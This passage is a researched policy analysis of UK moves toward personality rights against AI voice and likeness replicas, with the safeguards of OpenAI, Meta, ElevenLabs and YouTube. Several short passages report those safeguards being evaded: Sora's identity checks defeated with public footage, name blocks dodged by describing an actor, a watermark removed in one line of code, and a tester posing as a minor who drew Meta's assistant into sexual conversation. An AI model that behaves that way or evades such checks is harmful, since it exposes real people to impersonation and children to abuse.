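Training and imitation can each cause harm without the other, so they need different remedies. Even if a developer licensed every recording in its training set and included none of Judi Dench, someone could still upload a clip from an interview and clone her voice. A personality right would let her object, but it would not entitle a novelist to payment for books a developer used to train a chatbot.

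| What happens | Would a rule on licensing training help? | Would a personality right help? |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a chatbot on pirated novels | Yes, the copyright owners could demand payment | No |
| A user makes a fake video of an actor with a fully licensed model | No | Yes |
| A company trains on audiobooks without permission and sells a generic voice | Yes, though the money might go to publishers | No |
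| A company trains on a singer's albums without permission and sells songs in her voice | Yes, for the copying | Yes, for the imitation |

The singer in the last case would need both remedies, and Parliament would have to legislate for each of them.

Actors would also have to make sure that any money for training reached them. In September 2024 the American studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its film and television library. A deal like that meets the demand for licensing because the copyright owner has agreed to it, but it does not guarantee the actors any money. For that, they would need a contractual share or a separate legal right to payment.

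## How has the UK government responded?

The government has promised to consult on digital replicas but has not agreed to create personality rights. On the day Equity announced the letter, Inquisitr reported that DCMS would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation" and would open a consultation before the end of 2026. Ministers had promised it for the summer, and it does not appear to have opened by 5 December. Even if it opens before the end of the year, a new right is unlikely to take effect before late 2028.

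### What DCMS said

Inquisitr's report is second-hand but credible, because the phrase it quotes matches a written ministerial statement of 18 March, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). In that statement, ministers said they would seek views on how to address the harms of unauthorised replicas "while protecting legitimate innovation". DCMS probably reused the line when journalists called.

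If so, the letter had not changed the government's policy by the end of November. Only the date was new, and it was later than the one ministers had given in March.

Inquisitr could not tell whether Nandy had replied to the letter, but its article appeared within hours of the announcement. No reply seems to have been published in the following five days, which is a short time for a government department to respond. The petition is on a union campaign site, so it does not qualify for the official response that petitions on Parliament's site receive once they pass 10,000 signatures. Within days, Hayleigh Bosher, the Brunel academic who has drafted her own version of a personality right, launched another petition calling for such rights, according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026).

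The DCMS statement commits the government to very little. The government could "safeguard image rights" by creating the right Equity wants, giving platforms new takedown duties, or limiting what producers can put in contracts. "Legitimate innovation" is just as vague. In its March report, the government said replicas can be useful, for example when musicians use their own to make new songs or studios make an older actor look younger. A right based on consent would allow both. The phrase leaves unclear how ministers would treat companies that sell general-purpose video generators.

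### Two questions in a copyright consultation

The government first asked the public about digital replicas in December 2024, in the consultation that proposed the opt-out regime for AI training. *Personality rights in the UK*, a summary by the law firm CMS, said ministers were considering a new type of intellectual property protection for personality, but the consultation contained only two questions on the subject (43 and 44).

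Question 43 asked how far the government's proposals on AI training and transparency would give people enough control over the use of their image and voice in AI outputs. Question 44 asked respondents for their experience and evidence of replicas.

The first of these questions was odd, since rules on training do little to stop imitation. Most people who answered it said the proposals would not give them enough control. The government did not ask about data protection or privacy law, or explore harms such as sexual abuse and fraud. It therefore learned that many performers were worried, but respondents did not agree on what a new right should cover or who should have it.

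Officials also met representatives of creators, copyright owners, production companies and royalty-collecting societies. The UK Government reported that a personality right had the most support of the possible interventions. That is encouraging for Equity, but the attendees came from the creative industries, and technology companies were more sceptical in their written replies.

In the March 2026 report, ministers accepted there was a "potential case" for giving public figures, creative professionals and the general public better control over replicas of themselves. They proposed to explore commercial protections and whether these should form part of wider rights to personal image. This resembles Equity's plan for a property right for performers alongside a right for everyone to object. But ministers promised only to consider whether a personality right "may be appropriate".

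A second consultation was reasonable, since the first asked almost nothing about how a personality right would work. The delay is harder to defend, because the first consultation closed in February 2025 and it cannot have taken a year to find that most respondents to question 43 had said no.

### The consultation that missed the summer

The March statement listed four areas of work. The first was replicas, on which a consultation was to open "in the summer". The other three were a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report due in the autumn; a review of how creators can control their work online; and a working group on licensing for independent creators.

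In May, the government replied to the House of Lords committee that had recommended new protections against replicas. It agreed that the law was outdated and again said it would consult, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* lists replicas, labelling and creators' control of their work among the subjects of the reply. Ministers had already covered all three in March.

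The government does not seem to have explained publicly why the consultation then missed its summer target, but the most likely reason is that the department responsible for it ceased to exist.

### Who is responsible now

Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and dismissed its secretary of state, Liz Kendall. DSIT had issued the March statement, so the consultation lost both its department and its minister.

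Nandy stayed in the cabinet, and her department regained responsibility for digital policy, which it had held some years earlier, according to *CMS dept regains digital brief; Nandy stays put* (Mann, 2026). She formally took up the enlarged post on 21 July (Privy Council, 2026). Before the change, her department had published the March report jointly with DSIT, so at least some of her officials already knew the subject.

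Much of DSIT's other work moved to an expanded business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI and attends cabinet, but does not work for Nandy. On 4 September, the MP Chi Onwurah wrote to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) replied to a different committee chair from the Cabinet Office alone. He was writing about AI regulation in general, and described the safety and security of the British people as the government's "overriding priority".

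DCMS gained responsibility for online harms from DSIT and, according to the government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, digital identity policy from the Cabinet Office. Digital identity policy mostly concerns how people prove who they are online, not control of their face or voice. When Privacy Laws & Business reported on the changes, nobody yet knew which department would oversee the Information Commissioner's Office. This matters to performers because their best legal claim is often a data protection claim.

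The kind of law Equity wants would involve more than one department. If Parliament put the right in the 1988 copyright Act, the officials who deal with copyright would need to help draft it. A duty on platforms to remove replicas would be a matter for DCMS, which now handles online harms. Narayan would have an interest in any liability for AI developers. Ministers can settle such matters between them, but each department that has to agree could delay a proposal.

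*Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, published by the defence and security think tank RUSI, notes criticism that the reorganisation risks wasting time and lowering the priority of science and technology. But it argues that removing one of the seven departments involved in online safety and information threats could simplify that work.

For replicas, both views seem right. The reorganisation probably delayed work by several months, but it also gave one minister, Ian Murray, responsibility for both the creative industries and online safety. That makes sense for a right that performers would use largely against material on online platforms. DCMS gave the new date for the consultation, which suggests that it now leads on replicas, regardless of which department leads on copyright.

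### Nandy's pledge at the Labour conference

On 30 September Nandy promised the Labour Party conference that she would "tackle abusive and non-consensual images", as Equity reported the same day. Delegates also heard Georgia Harrison, a television presenter who campaigns against violence towards women and girls, describe how people had put private video of her online without her permission and how this had affected her. The video was genuine, so a law limited to AI replicas would not have covered it.

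Nandy said Labour would "call time on the violent indifference" towards online abuse and build a future in which abusive content is "not just removed, but removed forever". Since June, platforms have had to remove reported intimate images and copies of them. Promising to remove content forever goes much further, because someone who has saved a video can edit it and post it on another site, possibly one run from a country where British regulators have little influence.

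Fleming welcomed the pledge and called on the government to "act swiftly" on personality rights, which he argued would make artists and workers much better able to fight deepfakes. Equity was asking for considerably more than Nandy had offered. Her pledge could help an actress whose face appears in a fake sex scene, but it would not help an audiobook narrator whose cloned voice is used to advertise mattresses. The union's account of the speech contains no promise of a new right, and Equity would surely have quoted one if it had been made.

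### Dinenage's six questions

Two weeks later, on 13 October, the Conservative chair of the Commons committee, Caroline Dinenage, wrote to Murray. She raised the "exploitation of artists' images and voices" through deepfakes and replicas, and asked him to answer six questions by 30 October.

In mid-October, she asked who was now responsible for AI and copyright, when the government would launch the replica consultation, "originally scheduled for summer 2026", and what progress it had made in setting up the labelling taskforce. The taskforce's interim report was due that autumn, but her question about its creation does not suggest that she expected the report on time.

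She also asked about creators' interests in the government's AI strategy, support for collective licensing and when the review of creators' control over their work would be published. Under collective licensing, one organisation sells permission on behalf of many creators and shares out the money, which can suit creators who work on too small a scale to negotiate with an AI company themselves.

Murray does not seem to have published a reply by early December, a month after the deadline. DCMS answered one of the six questions, at least for now, when it gave a date in November. A committee chair cannot make a minister open a consultation, but the committee can call Murray to give evidence in public, where it would be awkward for him to have no date to offer.

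### Support in Parliament

In 2022 only 12 MPs signed the motion that backed Equity's campaign. Parliamentary interest is now much broader, though MPs and peers do not agree on what form legal protection should take.

The Lords committee has gone further than the government by recommending legislation. According to SCL, it was also concerned about the imitation of creative style, so some members may want a wider law than the one Equity describes.

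Onwurah, the Labour MP behind the "digital twin" proposal, chairs the Commons science and technology committee. Her Ten Minute Rule Bill has little chance of becoming law, because the government controls most of the time in the Commons. Dinenage has pressed ministers about replicas, but her letter does not endorse a particular right.

These politicians come from different parties, which should make it easier to build a majority for some kind of protection. But their support does not commit their parties to a personality right, and MPs who want to stop abusive images may be less keen to let a politician sue over an unflattering AI sketch. Labour has a large majority, so a government bill would almost certainly pass the Commons. Equity's main difficulty is getting ministers to write one and find time for it.

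### From a consultation to an Act

A consultation has no legal effect by itself. After it closes, officials read the responses and ministers decide whether to legislate. If they decide to, government lawyers draft a bill, which needs a place in the legislative programme. The government normally announces that programme in the King's Speech at the start of each parliamentary session, and sessions usually last about a year.

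In the House where the bill starts, members first debate its general principles at second reading. They then examine it clause by clause in committee, where they can amend it, and can amend it again at report stage before a final debate. The other House repeats these stages, and both must agree on the wording before the King gives Royal Assent. Even then, many provisions take effect only when a minister makes regulations to start them.

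Recent cases give an idea of how long this takes. The 2024 consultation was open for ten weeks, and the government published its full report almost 13 months after it closed. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, slowed by the copyright dispute, took about eight months to get through Parliament. Its offence of making fake intimate images came into force nearly eight months after that.

The table is based on the assumption that the replica consultation opens in December 2026 and lasts ten weeks. The faster timetable would need a minister who treats the subject as urgent.

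| Stage | Faster timetable | At the pace of recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation closes | Early March 2027 | Early March 2027 |
| Government announces its decision | September 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Government introduces a bill | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| Bill becomes an Act | Summer 2028 | Summer 2029 |
| Right takes effect | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |

The slower timetable overlaps with the next general election, which must take place by August 2029. A bill that has not passed when Parliament dissolves is lost, and the next government would have to decide whether to start again. If ministers take as long over this consultation as they did over the last one, they may have no time to legislate.

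Ministers might be able to legislate faster by adding the right to a bill already going through Parliament, if it deals with a sufficiently similar subject. Parliament did this with the offence of making fake intimate images, which it added to a bill mainly about data. That worked for a fairly narrow crime, but a new property right with licences, exceptions and rules for people who have died would need more scrutiny. It would therefore make sense to legislate first for a simple right to have a replica removed and leave the commercial right for later.

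Nandy could also save time by publishing draft clauses with the consultation. Respondents could then comment on specific provisions, such as a test for malice or an exception for satire, instead of repeating their general concerns about replicas. Even a detailed plan can be delayed, though, as Denmark's has been repeatedly.

Until then, film and television actors would have to rely mainly on their contracts. If Equity's members have approved the deal with Pact, it will last until the end of 2029, so on the slower timetable it would expire before the new right took effect.

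## How have AI companies responded?

OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, ElevenLabs, ByteDance and the trade body techUK do not appear to have commented on the letter by 5 December. Equity addressed it to a minister and named no company, so one can't infer anything from their silence. Several of these companies had already added safeguards against unauthorised replicas, often after a famous person complained. OpenAI and YouTube also support an American law on the subject. But testers have easily got round many of the safeguards, and none work on models that people run on their own computers.

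### OpenAI and Scarlett Johansson

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Scarlett Johansson in September 2023 to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. OpenAI released five voices that month, including one called Sky. Sky attracted little attention until May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a more expressive version. Altman posted the word "her" on X, apparently referring to the film *Her*, in which Johansson plays an AI assistant. Johansson said he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. Her lawyers asked OpenAI how it had made the voice, and the company withdrew Sky about a week after the demonstration.

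The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had hired the actress behind Sky months before Altman first contacted Johansson. The actress's agent said nobody had asked her to imitate Johansson. NPR had a laboratory at Arizona State University compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses, and Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others. The resemblance is strong, but a few actresses would come that close to any voice by chance.

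If OpenAI cast the voice actor before Johansson refused, it did not hire the actor in response to her refusal. It may still have wanted a voice like hers, and Altman's post suggests that he at least enjoyed the comparison. No court examined the evidence, because Johansson did not sue. She got the voice withdrawn through lawyers' letters and a public statement that newspapers worldwide reported, a method most performers could not use.

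### Sora and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Its policy required living people to opt in. A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of themselves moving their head and reading numbers aloud, then chose who else could use the resulting "cameo". They could also withdraw permission or delete a video that someone else had made with their cameo.

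Users generated videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, although he had not opted in. He complained to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and Hollywood talent agencies, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Cranston thanked the company for the improvement.

OpenAI already had a rule very close to the one Equity wants, so the problem was enforcement. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said it had got past Sora's identity checks within a day of launch by using public footage of well-known people. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but Cranston's experience also suggested that enforcement was weak.

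The rule for dead people was looser. OpenAI at first let users depict historical figures freely. After users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his estate objected and OpenAI blocked the videos. OpenAI also said that representatives of recently deceased people could ask it to stop users from depicting them. Because this is an opt-out, a family has to know about the tool before it can object.

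ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, faced a similar dispute in February 2026. A film-maker used its new video model, Seedance 2.0, to generate a video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt from a two-line description. SAG-AFTRA and the Hollywood studios protested, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. In both cases the company tightened its controls only after the videos had spread, and the complaints came from some of the best-connected people in the entertainment industry.

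### Consent checks and blocked names

A voice-cloning service can check consent by asking the user to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud. Software compares that recording with the sample to be cloned, and the service refuses if the voices do not match. This would stop someone who had only an audiobook to upload, but it would be less effective against someone who used another cloning tool to generate the sentence.

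Many services have not gone that far. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025. Four, including those from ElevenLabs and Lovo, let testers clone a voice from a recording if they only ticked a box or made a similar declaration that they had the right to do so. ElevenLabs used voice verification for a more advanced cloning service, but an impersonator could choose the simpler one.

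Companies can also block imitations of particular people. An image or video generator may reject requests that name an actor, although users can sometimes get round this by describing the actor or uploading a photograph. A voice service can compare each uploaded sample with a list of protected voices, a check that is harder to evade by rewording a request.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six voice tools in 2024 by trying to make them imitate eight politicians saying false things about elections. The tools produced convincing clips in 80% of 240 attempts, though that rate may have fallen since. ElevenLabs blocked the British and American politicians' voices but cloned those of politicians from elsewhere in Europe, which shows that a list of blocked voices protects only the people on it.

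A little-known audiobook narrator is unlikely to be on any list of blocked names. A company could add everyone, but it would need a record of everyone's voice, which many people would not want to give to an AI company. Checking that the speaker consents therefore protects ordinary people better than blocking names does.

### Finding replicas after publication

YouTube began offering likeness detection to some creators in October 2025. Creators supply an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube searches new uploads for matches. Creators can review the matches and ask YouTube to remove a video. YouTube then decides whether the video breaks its rules, taking parody and satire into account.

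The tool saves performers from searching for fakes by hand, but at launch it detected only faces, so it would have missed a cloned voice in a mattress advertisement. It can also return genuine footage of the person. It searches only YouTube, so a performer who is faked on other platforms would need a similar tool from each of them, which they may not offer.

In March 2026 a YouTube executive said that creators had requested few removals because most of the videos turned out to be harmless. This is some evidence that not every unauthorised replica is an attack. But these creators already earn money on YouTube and may welcome publicity that a schoolteacher would dread.

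Martin Lewis has been dealing with the same problem on Facebook for much longer. He sued the company in 2018 over scam advertisements that used his name and picture. He dropped the case the following January, when Facebook agreed to give £3 million to Citizens Advice and create a UK tool for reporting scam advertisements. The deepfake of him appeared on the site four years later. Seven years after the lawsuit, Facebook's parent company, Meta, introduced a system in Britain that compares faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of public figures who have agreed to take part. This should catch some fakes before anyone reports them.

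Labels have also worked poorly. OpenAI attached a hidden record of origin to Sora videos, using an industry standard called Content Credentials, but the record is of little use to viewers if a platform deletes or ignores it. When The Washington Post uploaded one of these videos to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a notice in the video's description.

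### Lobbying in Washington and London

Several technology companies support the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress. The Hollywood Reporter reported that YouTube and OpenAI backed the bill when members of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025. The sponsors introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists OpenAI, YouTube, IBM and TikTok among the revised bill's supporters. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company was "all in". Meta, xAI, ElevenLabs and ByteDance are not on the list, though that does not mean they oppose the bill.

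Music streaming companies were more guarded, although the sponsors had made technical changes specifically for them. Spotify said there was "still work to do". The Digital Media Association, the industry's trade body, welcomed changes that gave streaming services more certainty but said issues remained.

Platforms get favourable terms in the bill in return for their support. A platform would be liable for hosting a replica only if it knew that the person depicted had not authorised it. The narrator in the mattress advertisement would therefore have to find the advertisement and notify the platform before she could hold it responsible. The bill would also override future state laws on replicas, so companies would face fewer sets of rules.

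The May version also lets uploaders contest a removal, which the 2025 bill did not. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) explains that the uploader needs a notarised signature and must accept the jurisdiction of the federal courts. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, which would be too slow for a comedian whose sketch was removed during an election. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), but it was still not law in early December.

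The industry was less enthusiastic about a new right in Britain. In the consultation that closed in February 2025, technology companies generally thought existing law gave people enough control if properly enforced, the UK Government reported. Anthropic and techUK wanted a balanced and tailored approach rather than rejecting new rules outright, and Anthropic warned against "overbreadth that impedes new creativity and expression". On liability, Google objected to treating developers as co-creators, and some unnamed respondents wanted only users to be liable.

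A year later techUK said it disagreed with the House of Lords committee's recommendations, which included acting against unauthorised replicas. But its argument is almost entirely about AI training (techUK, 2026). techUK wants a copyright exception for text and data mining and warns that Britain could become "an AI taker rather than an AI maker". It gives no separate reason for opposing protection against replicas, so it would be unfair to treat the statement as a rejection of personality rights.

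The contrast between Washington and London could be explained by something other than hypocrisy. A single federal law can simplify compliance for a company that already faces different publicity rights in different states, whereas a new British right would only add to its obligations. The government also describes the views of the industry as a whole and does not say that OpenAI or YouTube opposed a British right. Ministers could still fairly ask both companies why they support a replica right for Americans and whether they would accept a similar one in Britain.

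### Judi Dench and Meta

Judi Dench, one of the letter's best-known signatories, has licensed an AI version of her voice. In September 2024 Meta announced that its AI assistant could speak in the voices of Dench, John Cena, Awkwafina, Keegan-Michael Key and Kristen Bell. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Meta had paid up to seven figures for such deals.

Dench's deal is consistent with the letter. She agreed to the use of her voice and was presumably well paid, whereas the signatories object to "unauthorised and malicious" replicas. Many of them would probably accept a replica if they could set the terms and the fee, although some headlines portray them as opponents of AI replicas in general.

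Even stars can struggle to enforce those terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta had assured the celebrities it would not use their voices in sexually explicit conversations. A tester for the newspaper, posing as a 14-year-old girl, still got the assistant to have one in Cena's voice. Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its product afterwards.

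Meta has not been consistent about consent either. It had paid some performers for their voices, but in August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious chatbots on its platforms that imitated Taylor Swift, Anne Hathaway and Johansson without permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Meta deleted about a dozen shortly before Reuters published its story.

### Voice marketplaces

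Less famous performers can sell the use of their voices through ElevenLabs' online library. They upload recordings, verify their identity and earn money when customers use the cloned voice, but they don't normally approve each script. In November 2025 the company opened a separate marketplace for famous voices, including Michael Caine's and those of dead stars such as Laurence Olivier. Customers of that marketplace must ask the person or their estate for permission.

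SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertisements, gives working actors more control. Performers set their own price, at or above the union's minimum, and each advertisement requires their consent. This is close to the project-by-project consent in Equity's proposed deal with Pact, and it shows that such a rule can work in advertising, where jobs are short and cheap.

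These markets help actors who want to sell a clone of their voice, but not those whose voices are already in circulation. In 2024 two American audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued ElevenLabs, alleging that it had based two of its stock voices on their recordings. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the claim. Licensed clones may also reduce the fees for ordinary recording work, even for actors who refuse to license their own.

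Some performers combine licensing with legal protection. Matthew McConaughey has invested in ElevenLabs and lets it produce a Spanish version of his newsletter in his voice. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) reports that he has also registered trade marks covering clips of his image and voice, including his catchphrase "alright, alright, alright".

### The Human Consent Registry

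Cate Blanchett, another of the letter's signatories, helped found a register through which people can tell AI companies what they permit. Her non-profit, RSL Media, launched in May 2026. Some reports say Javier Bardem launched the register with her, but RSL Media (2026) lists him as a supporter, together with Helen Mirren, Tom Hanks and Emma Thompson, who also signed Equity's letter.

The register opened on 23 June at an event in the European Parliament. A person verifies their identity and then chooses green to let AI systems use their name, voice, likeness and movements, yellow to allow this on certain terms, or red to refuse. Software converts the choice into a machine-readable form. Registration is free, and agents and unions can handle requests for the people they represent. RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026) says that AI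 systems "will be able to check" the register before using someone's identity. The announcement includes a statement from Flawless, a company that makes AI tools for film, but does not name any large AI developer that has agreed to check the register.

Two of the letter's signatories therefore support a system that lets people grant permission as well as refuse it. However, The Next Web points out that the register cannot compel anyone to respect a refusal. The mattress company that copied thirty seconds of an audiobook would have no reason to look the narrator up, and her red setting would give her no new claim against the company.

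The register could become more useful if a law backed it. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) suggests that under the NO FAKES Act, a company's failure to check or respect someone's settings might be evidence that it knowingly disregarded their rights. Even without such a law, an entry is a dated record that the person refused permission. But there are several competing systems for telling AI companies what they may use, and a performer may not know which ones a given company checks.

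Venable also warns that studios and other employers could require performers to give broad permission in the register before hiring them. An actor would then have chosen a yellow setting only to get the job. Unions can resist this better than individuals can, which is one reason contracts would still matter.

If checking a register became standard practice, companies might also assume that anyone who had not registered did not mind, which its founders surely do not intend. That would turn a consent system into an opt-out, and most schoolteachers would never have heard of the register. Equity wants a right under which nobody is assumed to have agreed until they say so. Parliament could recognise registers as a convenient way to give or refuse permission, as long as the law never treated a missing entry as consent.

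### Models anyone can download

All these safeguards depend on a company that controls the service and cares how people use it. ElevenLabs can examine a recording submitted through its website, refuse the request and close the account. In January 2024 it reportedly suspended the user who had cloned Joe Biden's voice for phone calls discouraging people from voting in New Hampshire. Thousands of voters had already received the calls, but the company could stop that account from making more.

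The developer of a downloadable model has much less control and cannot withdraw the model once a user has downloaded it. The developer can build in a watermark, but the user may be able to remove it. Fernandez and colleagues, who developed a more durable watermark for image generators in 2023, noted that users could disable the one supplied with the public version of Stable Diffusion by changing a single line of code.

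Users can also train add-ons that make a general model depict a particular person. The original developer's list of blocked names would not prevent this. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 such add-ons available to download, 96% of them depicting women. People had downloaded the add-ons nearly 15 million times. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

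The websites that host these files are easier to influence than the people who use the files. Civitai, the site with the largest collection, banned add-ons depicting real people in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media reported that within weeks, users had copied thousands of them to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models. The ban made the files harder for casual users to find, but it did not remove the copies people already had.

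A personality right could not recall them either, but it could require every host to act on a valid notice, including hosts under no commercial pressure to do so. The UK Government noted that creative industry representatives who met officials before the March 2026 report recognised that voluntary schemes existed, but that many still thought legislation was necessary. A law would mostly turn the large services' existing promises into duties that performers could enforce, and it would make more difference to companies that have promised nothing.
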